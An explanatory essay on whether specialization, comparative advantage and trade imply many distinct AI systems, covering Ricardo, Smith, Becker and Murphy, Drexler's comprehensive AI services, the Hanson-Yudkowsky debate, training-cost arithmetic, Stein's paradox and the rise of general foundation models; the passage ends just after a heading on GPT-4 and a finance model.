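# Specialization, comparative advantage and trade as reasons to expect many distinct AI systems

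## What specialization and trade have to do with the number of AI systems

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can be narrow, built for a single task such as translating text or reading X-rays, or general, able to do many kinds of work. Researchers have long disagreed about whether advanced AI will mostly consist of one general system, a few general systems, or many different systems that each do one thing and rely on the others for the rest. The answer affects who will hold power over the technology. Writers on AI governance call a world multipolar when several AI systems or their owners hold capability and power and none of them dominates. At first sight, it seems that a world of many specialists would have to be multipolar.

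Economics bears on the number of AI systems because human economies consist largely of specialists. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1994) estimate that a sixteenth-century European city had a few hundred occupations, while the phone book of a small American city when they wrote listed thousands of specialist trades. They also estimate that specialists made up 15 percent or less of doctors in the nineteenth century, but more than 75 percent of American doctors in the years before the paper. If specialization made people so much more productive, it might do the same for machines. Some forecasters expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of task-focused services, a view the engineer Eric Drexler set out at greatest length in 2019.

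How far that analogy holds depends on why specialization raises output. Matsui and Postlewaite (2000), in *Specialization of Labor and the Distribution of Income*, note that economists have concentrated on two reasons. The first, usually associated with David Ricardo, is that workers who differ in their relative abilities produce more when each does the task that suits them. The second, usually associated with Adam Smith, is that workers who start out the same produce more when each sticks to one task long enough to master it. Applied to AI systems, the first reason requires systems that already differ in their relative abilities, while the second requires systems that improve with practice.

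### Gains from differences that already exist

Ricardo (1817), in *On Foreign Trade*, supposed that a unit of cloth takes the labour of 100 men for a year in England and 90 in Portugal, and that a unit of wine takes 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs less labour for both. But making a unit of wine means giving up 1.2 units of cloth in England and only about 0.89 in Portugal. Both countries therefore do better if Portugal makes wine, England makes cloth, and they trade each unit of wine for an amount of cloth between those two figures.

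The opportunity cost of making something is what the producer gives up to make it. The producer with the lowest opportunity cost for something has the comparative advantage in it, even if another producer can make it faster.

The same arithmetic works for computers. Suppose one firm runs an AI system A and another runs a system B, each on its own computer. In one computer-hour, A can produce 10 mathematical proofs, 10 translations, or any mixture in between. B can produce 2 proofs, 6 translations, or any mixture in between. A is faster at both jobs. But each extra proof means 1 fewer translation from A and 3 fewer from B, so A has the comparative advantage in proofs. B has it in translations, because each extra translation reduces B's output of proofs by a third of a proof and A's by a whole one.

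Suppose that without trade, A's owner spends 70% of the hour on proofs and B's owner spends half. The table shows what each owner has at the end of the hour in that case and in a second case with trade. In the second case, each system does only the work in which it has a comparative advantage, and the owners then swap 3 translations for 1.5 proofs, a rate of 2 translations per proof.

| | Without exchange | With exchange |
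|---|---|---|
| A's owner | 7 proofs, 3 translations | 8.5 proofs, 3 translations |
| B's owner | 1 proof, 3 translations | 1.5 proofs, 3 translations |
| Together | 8 proofs, 6 translations | 10 proofs, 6 translations |

The two systems now produce two more proofs in total, with no fewer translations and no improvement in either system. Who gets the extra proofs depends on the price. At 1 translation per proof, B's owner would get both and A's owner would be no better off. At 3 translations per proof, the reverse would be true. Any price strictly between 1 and 3 makes both owners better off, and outside that range one of them would rather not trade.

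The more productive party also gains from trade, though people tend to find this harder to believe than that the less productive one gains. In *Of the Laws of Interchange between Nations*, Mill (1844) gives an example in which Poland needs 100 days of labour to produce a quantity of corn that takes England 200, and 100 days to produce a quantity of cloth that takes England 150. In exchange for corn that took 100 days to produce, Poland could at best get the cloth England makes in 200 days, which would take Poland about 133 days to make. Mill adds that Ricardo had shown that the result still holds when money is introduced.

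In all these cases, the gain from trade comes from a difference in ratios. Ricardo gives the example of two men who can both make shoes and hats, one of them better by a fifth at hats and by a third at shoes. Both gain by specializing because those two advantages differ. If the advantages were equal, the gain would disappear. For example, if B could make 2 proofs or 2 translations in an hour, it would be five times worse than A at both, each system would give up one translation per proof, and trade would add nothing.

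Ricardo acknowledged that his argument also depends on capital and labour not moving freely between countries. If English capital and labour could move to Portugal, he wrote, it would be better to make both the wine and the cloth there. He relied on people's reluctance to send their money or themselves abroad. The computer example likewise assumes that B's hardware cannot run A instead.

Matsui and Postlewaite add a case in which one worker is better at everything and dividing the work still creates more value. Suppose two workers assemble cars at the same speed, but everything the abler one does is worth twice as much because the parts last longer. Working alone, they produce one car worth *v* and one worth 2*v*, or 3*v* in all. Suppose also that half the assembly time, such as the electrical work, accounts for three quarters of a car's value. If the abler worker does that half on both cars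 and the other worker does the rest, each car is worth 1.75*v* and the pair 3.5*v*. The gain comes from using the scarce ability where quality matters most. For AI, this would be a reason to keep a weaker system for the undemanding parts of a job, provided that time on the stronger one is scarce.

### Gains from doing one thing

Ricardo's example starts with producers who already differ, whereas Smith thought that most differences between people develop later. In *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, a chapter of his *Wealth of Nations* (1776), he describes a philosopher and a street porter who were very much alike until the age of six or eight and then went into different employments. He argues that their different talents are mainly an effect of the division of labour and only to a small degree its cause. He also explains why differences are useless without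 trade. Mastiffs, greyhounds and sheepdogs differ far more by nature than philosophers and porters do, but dogs cannot trade, so the mastiff gets no benefit from the greyhound's speed.

Smith illustrates the size of the gain in the book's best-known passage, from *Of the Division of Labor*. He describes a poorly equipped workshop where ten men shared the roughly eighteen operations of making a pin and produced more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He attributes such results to the dexterity that comes with repetition, the time saved by not switching between jobs, and the machines people invent when they focus on a single operation.

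Rosen (1983), in *Specialization and Human Capital*, made the idea more precise by basing it on fixed costs. Learning a skill costs the same however much a worker later uses it, so workers do better to learn few skills and use them heavily. Mukoyama and Şahin (2005), in *Specialization and Human Capital in Search Equilibrium*, restate this as a small model. A worker has one unit of working time and can do two tasks, both paying a wage *w*. Learning one task costs *c*<sub>S</sub>, and learning both costs a larger sum, *c*<sub>G</sub>. Nobody can work at both tasks at once, so the generalist's second skill adds nothing to earnings. The specialist therefore nets *w* − *c*<sub>S</sub> and the generalist *w* − *c*<sub>G</sub>. With a wage of 10 and learning costs of 2 and 3, the specialist nets 8 and the generalist 7.

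A generalist can do better than a specialist when the future is uncertain, a point that Mukoyama and Şahin credit to earlier work by Kevin Murphy. Suppose one of the two tasks will pay 10 and the other nothing, with even odds, and the worker learns which only after training. After training costs, the specialist can expect to earn 5 − 2 = 3, while the generalist is certain to earn 10 − 3 = 7. In general, the generalist does better whenever the second skill costs less than half the wage. A company that trains an AI system without knowing what its customers will ask for is in much the same position.

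Becker and Murphy start from workers who are identical at birth and hold that "specialization is what produces most comparative advantages". In other words, the differences that Ricardo took as given are mostly the product of Smith's process. Their model goes as follows. A product requires a great many tasks, all of them necessary, and a team of *n* workers splits them equally. If the team doubles in size, each worker has half as many tasks and twice the time for each. Part of that time goes into learning the task, and the learning raises the yield of every hour worked afterwards, so output on the task more than doubles. But larger teams also bring shirking, disputes over shares, misunderstandings and breakdowns in supply. Net output per worker is then

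*y* = *K n*<sup>θ</sup> − *λ n*<sup>β</sup>

where *K* stands for technology and general knowledge, θ for the strength of the learning effect, *λ* for the level of coordination costs and β for how steeply they climb. As long as β is larger than θ, there is a best team size:

*n*\* = (θ*K* / β*λ*)<sup>1/(β − θ)</sup>

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose *K* = 12, θ = ½ and β = 1. If the coordination cost *λ* is 1, the best team has 36 workers, each doing one thirty-sixth of the job. The best team shrinks to 9 workers at *λ* = 2, and to a single worker who does everything at *λ* = 6. More knowledge (a larger *K*) has the opposite effect and favours narrower specialists, which is how Becker and Murphy explain the spread of occupations in rich countries.

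Smith thought the size of the market was the main limit on specialization. Becker and Murphy disagree. They point out that any large city has many paediatricians with essentially the same skills, even though there are enough customers for them to specialize further. Narrower specialization would be impractical because parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to take the child from one expert to the next. Paediatricians do specialize in liver disease and cancer, where detection and treatment take a great deal of knowledge.

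Coordination costs can also fall when one person learns both specialties. Becker and Murphy note that a growing number of people have degrees in both law and economics, and that fewer have degrees in both medicine and economics because a medical degree costs much more. For AI, the comparison is between the cost of adding one more skill to a system that already has many and the effort of handing work between two systems: describing the task, checking the result, and finding out which system made a mistake.

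### How developers train, adapt and run a general-purpose model

Most of the AI systems that matter here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, then repeatedly feed the network examples, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly to reduce them. For a language model, the examples are mostly stretches of text, and the network learns to predict the next fragment of a word. A network trained this way on broad data, then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems, is called a general-purpose model (or foundation model). People can use it for many tasks that nobody singled out in advance. The most capable general-purpose models at a given date are called frontier models.

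Training on one task often improves performance on another, which researchers call transfer. When it does harm instead, they speak of negative transfer.

A developer who wants a narrower model can fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular use. The existing model is called the base model, and all the models that descend from it form a lineage. The developer can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, or train a model from scratch on data from a single field. Any of these methods can produce a specialist model, one that is weaker or unusable outside its own task or field.

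The developer pays for training once, but the cost of inference, which means running the finished model, recurs with every request. In the terms of the economists above, training therefore resembles schooling and inference resembles hours of work. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has it can run copies at the same time on as many machines as they can afford. The software around a model, called the scaffold, supplies tools, memory and a role to play, and may run several copies together. Some services use routing, which sends each request to one of several models according to its difficulty or subject. A mixture of experts, by contrast, is a single model in which each piece of input activates only a few of many sub-networks.

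### Four meanings of "many AI systems"

"Many AI systems" can mean at least four things: many running copies, sets of weights, independently trained lineages, or owners. One of these counts can be very large while another is very small.

| Situation | Running copies | Sets of weights | Lineages | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm serves the public with a single model | thousands | 1 | 1 | 1 |
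| The firm replaces it with 50 fine-tuned specialists | thousands | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Hospitals and banks each fine-tune the same downloadable model | thousands | many | 1 | many |
| Three firms each train a general-purpose model from scratch | thousands | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An argument for expecting many AI systems in one sense may not support expecting many in another. The volume of work is enough to explain thousands of running copies without specialization, just as a big city needs many paediatricians who all know the same things. The gains that Ricardo and Smith described require producers with different abilities. That is a reason to expect several sets of weights, or perhaps only copies of one model with different tools and instructions, if those make enough of a difference. Fifty fine-tuned specialists could have these different abilities and still come from the same base model, sharing any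 faults it had.

Gains from specialization also don't require more than one owner. If a single firm owned both A and B, it would still assign A to proofs and B to translations, and it would gain the two extra proofs without a market or prices. Becker and Murphy's definition of a team covers both workers inside one firm and firms that trade with each other, and in their account the choice between the two depends on which way of coordinating costs less. Anyone arguing from specialized AI to a multipolar world therefore also has to show that coordination between owners will cost little, or that something else, such as law or rivalry, will keep the owners apart. There may also be several owners with hardly any specialization. Three firms with general-purpose models of similar ability would face nearly the same opportunity costs, and on Ricardo's reasoning they would have little to sell one another.

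## The forecasts of many narrow AI services

The idea that specialized programs might trade with one another is much older than general-purpose models. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Miller and Drexler proposed running large computer systems as markets, which they called agoric systems after the agora, the marketplace of a Greek city. The traders are pieces of software called objects, which range from a small piece of code to a whole database. No object can read or alter the inside of another. Objects pay the owners of the processors and storage they use. Each object passes its costs on to the object or person it works for and may add a royalty, so the final user pays for everything. Miller and Drexler's companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (1988), described auctions for processor time and markets for storage based on negotiation.

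Miller and Drexler's main reason for wanting a market came from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that prices let people use more knowledge than any one of them has. Thousands of programmers each know which trade-offs matter in their own programs, and Miller and Drexler doubted that an operating system with fixed rules could take all of that knowledge into account. They took specialists for granted, since different authors write different programs, and explained why the programs should trade.

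They also expected software markets to differ from human ones, because the supply of a specialized program can grow almost instantly by copying and shrink again without hurting anyone. But for small enough jobs, accounting and negotiating would cost more than a better use of the machine could save, so they expected small objects to group together into something like firms, forming "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

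### Progress that many parties share

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI system could improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found tools that help improve one another. It sells almost nothing and keeps improving the tools in private until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would make such a business plan believable.

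The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s the team had lost most of its funding, and its tools had apparently not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that besides a few key insights, most tools need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

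He then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. If firms buy inputs from each other, a winner's suppliers share in its gains. If information leaks and competitors share standards, they can copy whatever works. If competitors can adapt to different niches, they may all survive. The gap widens when, for example, past wins make the next win easier or quality depends on a few crucial choices.

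Yudkowsky agreed with every condition on the list and added some of his own. One was recursivity, which he defined as how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to further improvement. He thought that this, together with the advantage from past wins, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. If he was right, an AI system that improves its own design might produce in private the small insights that Hanson expected from a community. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AI systems would have more of a cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. These exchanges were about how many parties would hold power, and the two men discussed specialization only in terms of niches and the buying of inputs.

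### Drexler's AI services

Drexler (2019) later put specialization at the centre of the forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which brought together notes he had circulated between December 2016 and November 2018. Drexler describes AI by the services it provides, meaning the tasks it performs for a person or another system, such as translation, image recognition or engineering design. Complex services combine simpler ones, and some services only coordinate others. Drexler calls services comprehensive AI services (CAIS) once they can cover any task, including developing new services. Earlier studies of advanced AI had typically pictured it as artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the form of a single agent that pursues goals and may improve itself.

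In this picture, developing a service is separate from using it. A translation service doesn't need the means to develop AI, and developers can use far more computation to build it than it uses on a typical request. They can also pool experience, as in Drexler's example of self-driving cars, where a central development system can learn from millions of miles of driving per day.

A service has a narrow task but can have broad knowledge. A translation service finishes its task once it has translated a text, but Drexler thought it could benefit from training on indefinitely broad text and from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. This is in tension with the rest of his case. If good translation requires a lot of chemistry, a translation service and a chemistry service have to learn many of the same things, and a developer who trains them separately has to teach them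 those things twice.

Drexler's argument for specialists starts with organizations, which can do things that no individual can because their members have different knowledge and skills. Different people can learn organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations separately and at the same time, because these fields depend little on each other. People have to divide up learning this way because they learn slowly and there is so much to know. Drexler holds that similar considerations apply to machine learning, writing that "Loosely-coupled bodies of knowledge call for loosely-coupled learning processes". The step from people to machines is the least supported part of the argument, because one person has only a few decades to learn, whereas a developer who wants a single network to learn all four fields can use more computers.

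Drexler makes a similar case about performing tasks. A chemical plant needs chemists, engineers and accountants, but their daily tasks have so little in common that merging them would bring little benefit. Coordinating them is a separate job that overlaps only slightly with what each of them knows. Drexler argues that a single opaque system running the whole plant would have to divide the tasks internally in the same way. He cites a translation network whose parts specialized during training. But a system with specialized parts is still one system, so this point does little to show that there will be many.

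The AI of the time seemed to support him, since developers used different networks to recognize faces, classify images, play Go and translate. Drexler wrote that "generality is a challenge, not a default", and he expected diminishing returns from extending one system to all human knowledge. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reassessment from more than four years later, faults him for neglecting foundation models. His own retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, still presents general intelligence as a property of systems of services.

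### Covering every task

Users want something that can do whatever they ask, even if every service behind it is narrow. Drexler's solution is to think of all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile on a floor. A more general service covers a larger region, and any gaps are tasks that no service can do yet.

He thought this might also be a practical way to build such a system. Neural networks already turn images, sentences and products into vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar things get similar lists. The most common measure of closeness between two vectors *q* and *k* is cosine similarity:

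cos(*q*, *k*) = (*q* · *k*) / (|*q*| |*k*|)

It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, and it is usually close to 0 for two random vectors with many entries. Developers could train a system to give every request a vector *q* and every service a vector *k*, and then pass each request to the service whose vector is closest.

Suppose, for example, that the three numbers in a vector stand for vision, language and planning. A request to describe a street photograph has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a request to plan a route from written instructions has the vector (0, 0.6, 0.8).

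| Service | Vector | Similarity to the photograph request | Similarity to the route request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labeller | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Translator | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Caption writer for indoor photographs | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Route planner for map coordinates | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.80 |

If the system requires a similarity of at least 0.9, the caption writer gets the photograph and the route request falls into a gap where no service qualifies. A real system would use many more numbers to represent features such as the subject, the kind of output and how quickly the user needs an answer. Drexler did not expect the search to be slow, citing an algorithm that can find 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million vectors within milliseconds on a single processor. He notes that the retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products at a scale of billions of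 items and customers.

When no existing service fits a task, other services can create one. A near match, such as the route planner, can be fine-tuned. Failing that, a metalearning system, which learns how to learn new tasks, can train a new service on demand. Drexler's next fallback is automated AI research, which would search for a suitable network design, training method and dataset. Each fallback covers more tasks than the one before but is slower and more expensive, and the first use of a new service requires the data and computation to train it. Drexler argues that these fallbacks reduce developers' need to make any single model broader, and that the whole collection of services amounts to general intelligence without a general agent.

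Drexler holds that automated AI development is compatible with both strong and weak centralization, and that accelerating progress could strongly concentrate capabilities. He forecasts many services, which mostly means many sets of weights, but does not predict who will own them.

### How large a service should be

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a response to Drexler, Hanson (2019) compares the fear of a few all-powerful AI agents with Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end with a few giant firms running everything. He had argued before that innovation is rarely lumpy, meaning that single advances rarely put one party far ahead. He saw Drexler as making a similar claim about tasks. A lumpy service does a wide range of tasks because splitting them among several services would be much less efficient.

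Economists ask a similar question about firms, which they call "make or buy". A car maker, for example, can build its own seats or order them from a supplier. Making the part tends to be better when it needs tight coordination with the firm's main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with an outsider. Otherwise, Hanson writes, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, so most scholars don't expect unregulated firms to become huge. He thinks the critics of AI services ignore this history. He also names several things that encourage large technology firms today, including patent pools, the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them. He argues that if large AI firms are dangerous, reducing these incentives should be a priority.

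Make-or-buy reasoning about firms can explain how much work an owner takes on, but not whether one set of weights should do more than one job, because one owner can run many specialized systems.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson said that most of the value of tools, in both industry and education, lies in the many specific ones and relatively little in the most general. He expected intelligence to be similar, made up of many tools that are not fully general. He thought AI was probably at least a century away. He said that examples of single, large innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance could change his view of intelligence.

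### The argument in numbered premises

No single text contains the whole argument for many specialized AI systems that trade. The version below combines them.

1. Most of what a system has to learn for one kind of work is of little use for another.
2. For the same level of skill, it therefore costs less to train separate systems, each in its own field, than to train one system in everything.
3. Once trained, a specialist does its task better than a general system that costs as much to run, or equally well for less.
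4. Large jobs divide into parts that different systems can do, and little is lost when one system hands work to another.
5. When a new task comes up, combining existing services or creating a new one is quick and cheap enough that nobody needs a general system for it.
6. Progress comes in many small steps that spread between developers, so nobody gets far ahead in most tasks at once.
7. Except where tasks need tight coordination, it costs less to buy a service from another owner than to provide it oneself.

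Premises 1 to 5 come mostly from Drexler and support the conclusion that advanced AI will consist of many specialized sets of weights. Premises 6 and 7 come from Hanson and from Miller and Drexler, and support the further conclusion that these sets of weights will have many owners who trade with each other. Either conclusion could be true without the other.

Premise 3 could be true even if premises 1 and 2 were false. It might be cheapest to train one broad model and then derive specialists from it that cost less to run. There would then be many sets of weights, perhaps all descended from the same model.

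### The objections of 2019

The premises about learning and dividing up work met objections almost at once. In *Drexler on AI Risk*, McCluskey (2019) doubted that standard software practice was a good guide to advanced AI. In a passage Hanson quotes, he granted that modularity normally makes software easier to develop but thought it mattered less for machine learning. Miller and Drexler had explained in 1988 that programmers value modularity because, as programs grew, one part would change shared data in ways the other parts were not written to handle. Training sets a neural network's weights, so no programmer has to keep track of its parts in that way. McCluskey also worried that if people had to break the job of curing cancer into narrower goals and check each one, the cure might arrive hours or months later than it would from a single agent, and the delay could tempt someone to use the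 agent.

Hanson replied that people have often overestimated how easy it is to build large software systems without much structure. He wrote that even the best machine-learning systems of the time had a lot of structure, and that systems of much larger scope would need a lot more. This is a good answer to anyone who expects future AI to be one unstructured system, but premises 2 and 3 also require the useful boundaries to fall between tasks, so that separate systems can take one task each.

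Rohin Shah, who summarized *Reframing Superintelligence* for the forum LessWrong, based his objection on the record of deep learning. Developers used to build many systems as a chain of hand-designed stages. In end-to-end training, one network learns the whole path from input to output. Shah noted that end-to-end training had beaten structured approaches in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be doing so in robotics. He agreed that services would come first, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computation. But he expected a single AGI agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

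Drexler had already addressed this in his report. He thought that training networks end to end was the best way for researchers to explore what networks can do, but that engineers would combine reliable building blocks into larger systems. He also held that general capability consists of many end-to-end tasks, each of which could have its own network. The successes Shah listed showed that one network could replace the stages within a field such as vision. They don't decide between the two views, because the forecast of many services depends on whether one network can also replace the separate systems for vision, language and robotics.

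Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he doubted premise 4, and used his own essay as an example. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, reading and background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. He accepted that an AGI might have modules, but expected modules that a system had learned for itself to outperform those whose roles people had to specify or understand.

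Ngo raised a related problem for premise 5. Combining services to do an unfamiliar task seems to take a broad understanding of the world, so the system that coordinates them might itself have to be general. Ngo guessed that Drexler would split the coordinator into narrower services as well. If so, he wrote, their disagreement was really about how well such a divided system could compete.

Ngo objected to premises 1 and 2 because people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many AI services need similar faculties, merging them would probably be more efficient, an example of economies of scope. A merged system that could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, without retraining, would be better still. Ngo thought such a system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

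In Drexler's report, services can share a faculty without being merged. A developer trains one service for that faculty and any other service can call on it, which Drexler describes as a form of transfer learning. The services that fill gaps between tiles pick up new tasks. How well sharing works depends on how much of a faculty one system can pass to another. An image recognizer can return a label that any other program can use. It is harder to say what a shared service for common sense would return, since almost every step of almost every task relies on common sense.

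## Why one broadly trained model came to beat many narrow ones

If almost every task relies on common sense, a developer who trains one broad model has to pay for teaching common sense only once, rather than once for each task's separate system. Most developers of language models chose to train broad models after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, a hundred times as many as the model before it. It could often pick up a new task from a few solved examples that the user typed before the question. This technique, called few-shot prompting, doesn't change the weights. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) note in *BloombergGPT* that later work on large language models focused almost entirely on general ones.

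### One training bill for many tasks

The reassessment that faulted Drexler for neglecting foundation models illustrates the saving with made-up figures. Suppose training a system from scratch to automate any one task costs $1 trillion. A developer could instead spend $999 billion on one general-purpose model, then $1 billion adapting it to each task.

| Number of tasks | Separate systems | One general model, adapted to each task | Cost per task with the general model |
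|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion | $100.9 billion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion | about $11 billion |

For a single task the two methods cost the same. For 100 tasks, training separate systems costs about 91 times as much.

These figures favor the general model because they make broad training slightly cheaper than training for one task, whereas a model probably has to learn more to be useful everywhere. The general model is cheaper once the number of tasks exceeds *F* / (*s* − *a*), where *F* is the cost of the general model, *a* the cost of adapting it to a task and *s* the cost of a separate system. If the general model cost $20 trillion, or 20 times as much as a separate system, a developer would need at least 21 tasks for it to be cheaper. If adapting it also cost $500 billion per task, the developer would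 need more than 40. If adapting it cost as much as training a separate system from scratch, the general model would never be cheaper.

Rosen's workers do best by learning few skills, because they can use only one at a time. The owner of a model can run many copies of it and use all of its skills at once. The cost of learning a skill therefore gives the owner a reason to spread that learning over as many tasks as possible.

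The saving comes from having fewer lineages, each of which can still include many sets of weights. The calculation also depends on adaptation requiring little additional training, which is possible only if much of what the model learned from other material is useful for the new task.

### Pooling data on unrelated subjects

In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein proved that, in one sense, data on one subject can help with another, even if the two are unrelated. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues against general AI systems overall but finds this statistical argument for them very compelling.

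Stein's paradox concerns estimating three or more numbers from one noisy measurement of each. The obvious method is to use each measurement as the estimate. Stein proved that another method has a lower expected total error whatever the true numbers are. The total error is the sum of the squared differences between the estimates and the true numbers. The proof assumes that the measurements are independent and have normally distributed errors with the same known variance *σ*².

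Stein and Willard James later published a simple version of the better method. For *T* numbers with measurements *Y*<sub>1</sub> to *Y*<sub>T</sub>, Feldman, Gupta and Frigyik (2011), in *Multi-Task Averaging*, give it as

estimate of number *t* = (1 − (*T* − 2)*σ*² / (*Y*<sub>1</sub>² + … + *Y*<sub>T</sub>²)) × *Y*<sub>t</sub>

The part in the outer brackets is the same for every number and usually lies between 0 and 1, so the method pulls all the measurements towards zero. This helps because noise tends to make measurements too large. On average, the square of a measurement exceeds the square of the true number by *σ*². One measurement isn't enough to tell how much of it is noise, but the sum of all the squares gives a rough idea, so the estimate of each number uses the data on all the others.

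Suppose the variance is 9, so a typical error is about 3, and the three measurements are 2, 4 and 4. Their squares add to 36, so the multiplier is 1 − 9/36 = 0.75. The table shows the result if the true numbers are 1, 1 and 5.

| | True number | Measurement | Pooled estimate | Squared error of measurement | Squared error of pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
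| Second | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | | | 11 | 8.25 |

The total error falls by a quarter, but the third estimate gets worse because its measurement was already too low. The total could have risen too if the true numbers had been different. Stein's guarantee applies to the average error over many repetitions of the measurements.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, used the method to predict how 18 baseball players would bat for the rest of the 1970 season, given their averages after their first 45 times at bat. They pulled these averages towards the group's average instead of towards zero. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, measured on a scale that gives every player's average about the same variance. Fifteen predictions improved and three got worse. One of the three was for Roberto Clemente,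 whose record in other years showed that he was an exceptional hitter. He had batted .400 so far and batted .346 from then on, but the method predicted .290.

Clemente's prediction was only slightly worse than his raw average would have been, but the loss can be much larger. According to Efron and Morris, the expected squared error for one player out of 18 can reach 4.6 times that of his raw average. They found that limiting how far the method moves any one estimate could reduce this to about 1.5 times while keeping 80 percent of the total gain. The total may be what matters to a company that sells one model for thousands of uses, but Stein's result doesn't guarantee any improvement for a hospital that only wants to read X-rays.

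The gain from pooling can also be very small when the true values are far apart, as Vassend, Sober and Fitelson explain in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*. It also shrinks as data on each task accumulate. If each measurement in the table were the average of nine measurements, the variance would be 1 instead of 9, and the multiplier would be about 0.97. Pooling therefore helps most on tasks with little data. Feldman and colleagues developed a related method that pulls averages towards each other according to how similar the tasks are, which reduced errors by more than 30 percent in estimating sales and students' final grades.

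Vassend and colleagues also give an example showing that pooled estimates may have little to do with knowledge. Suppose a statistician adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the baseball problem, and 40 percent of a sample of cars are foreign. The method pulls this figure down towards the overall average of about 27 percent. If the statistician had recorded the share of domestic cars instead, the method would have pulled 60 percent down towards roughly the same average. The two estimates contradict each other because they don't add up to 100 percent. Either choice lowers the expected total error, even though the statistician has learned nothing about cars from the baseball data.

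El-Mhamdi and colleagues see two main weaknesses in the statistical argument. It leaves out the amount of computation needed, which may be much higher for the pooled method. It also assumes that all the data are safe to learn from, but pooling makes it easier to identify people by combining records and easier for malicious users to corrupt the whole system with false data.

Stein's theorem also does not apply directly to neural networks. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) applies the idea to language models that learn from answers a program can check, but it uses a new formula derived for that setting. Even where pooling works, it produces a separate estimate for each number. The argument therefore supports learning from shared data but leaves open whether one set of weights should do all the tasks.

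### Transfer and the bitter lesson

Transfer can do more than Stein's method because it draws on what tasks have in common. A network that learns to predict medical text has to learn grammar, arithmetic and everyday facts as well as medicine. It can learn most of these from general text, which is far more plentiful than medical text. When Wu and colleagues built a language model for finance, nearly half of the text they collected was general. They expected its variety to help the model with new fields and possibly with finance itself.

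Gains in general ability carried over to finance. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, tested two of OpenAI's general models, the one behind the original ChatGPT and its more capable successor, GPT-4. On a set of numerical questions about financial reports, with no solved examples in the prompt, the older model got 49 percent right and GPT-4 got 69 percent. On a test of recognizing how companies and people in financial filings are related, the score doubled from 21 to 42 out of 100. GPT-4 may also have seen more financial text in training, so its greater general ability may not explain all of the improvement.

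In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) looks back on 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use more computation win in the end, by a large margin. Researchers keep building their own knowledge of a field into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and methods based on search and learning overtake these programs as computation gets cheaper. In chess, for example, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

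Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is about general methods, though people sometimes take it as an argument for general-purpose models. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 used a general method but could only play chess. A developer could fully accept Sutton's argument and still train a separate network for every task.

Sutton's "bitter lesson" weakens one argument for specialists, which is that a firm with deep knowledge of a field can build a better model for it. If data and computation matter more than such knowledge, the advantage goes to whoever can afford the largest training run. A developer who can spread the cost over many tasks can more easily afford a large run. His claim about the long run therefore supports broad models only when combined with the savings from sharing training costs across tasks.

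Medical language models fit this pattern. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, write that training on medical text gave the first generation of foundation models a clear advantage. Small models such as PubMedBERT and BioGPT did well on medical tasks because developers had trained them on medical papers. Much larger general models then did better on medical exam questions without specialized medical training.

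### GPT-4 against a finance model

The finance and medical comparisons below date from 2023 and use general models that developers have long since replaced, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

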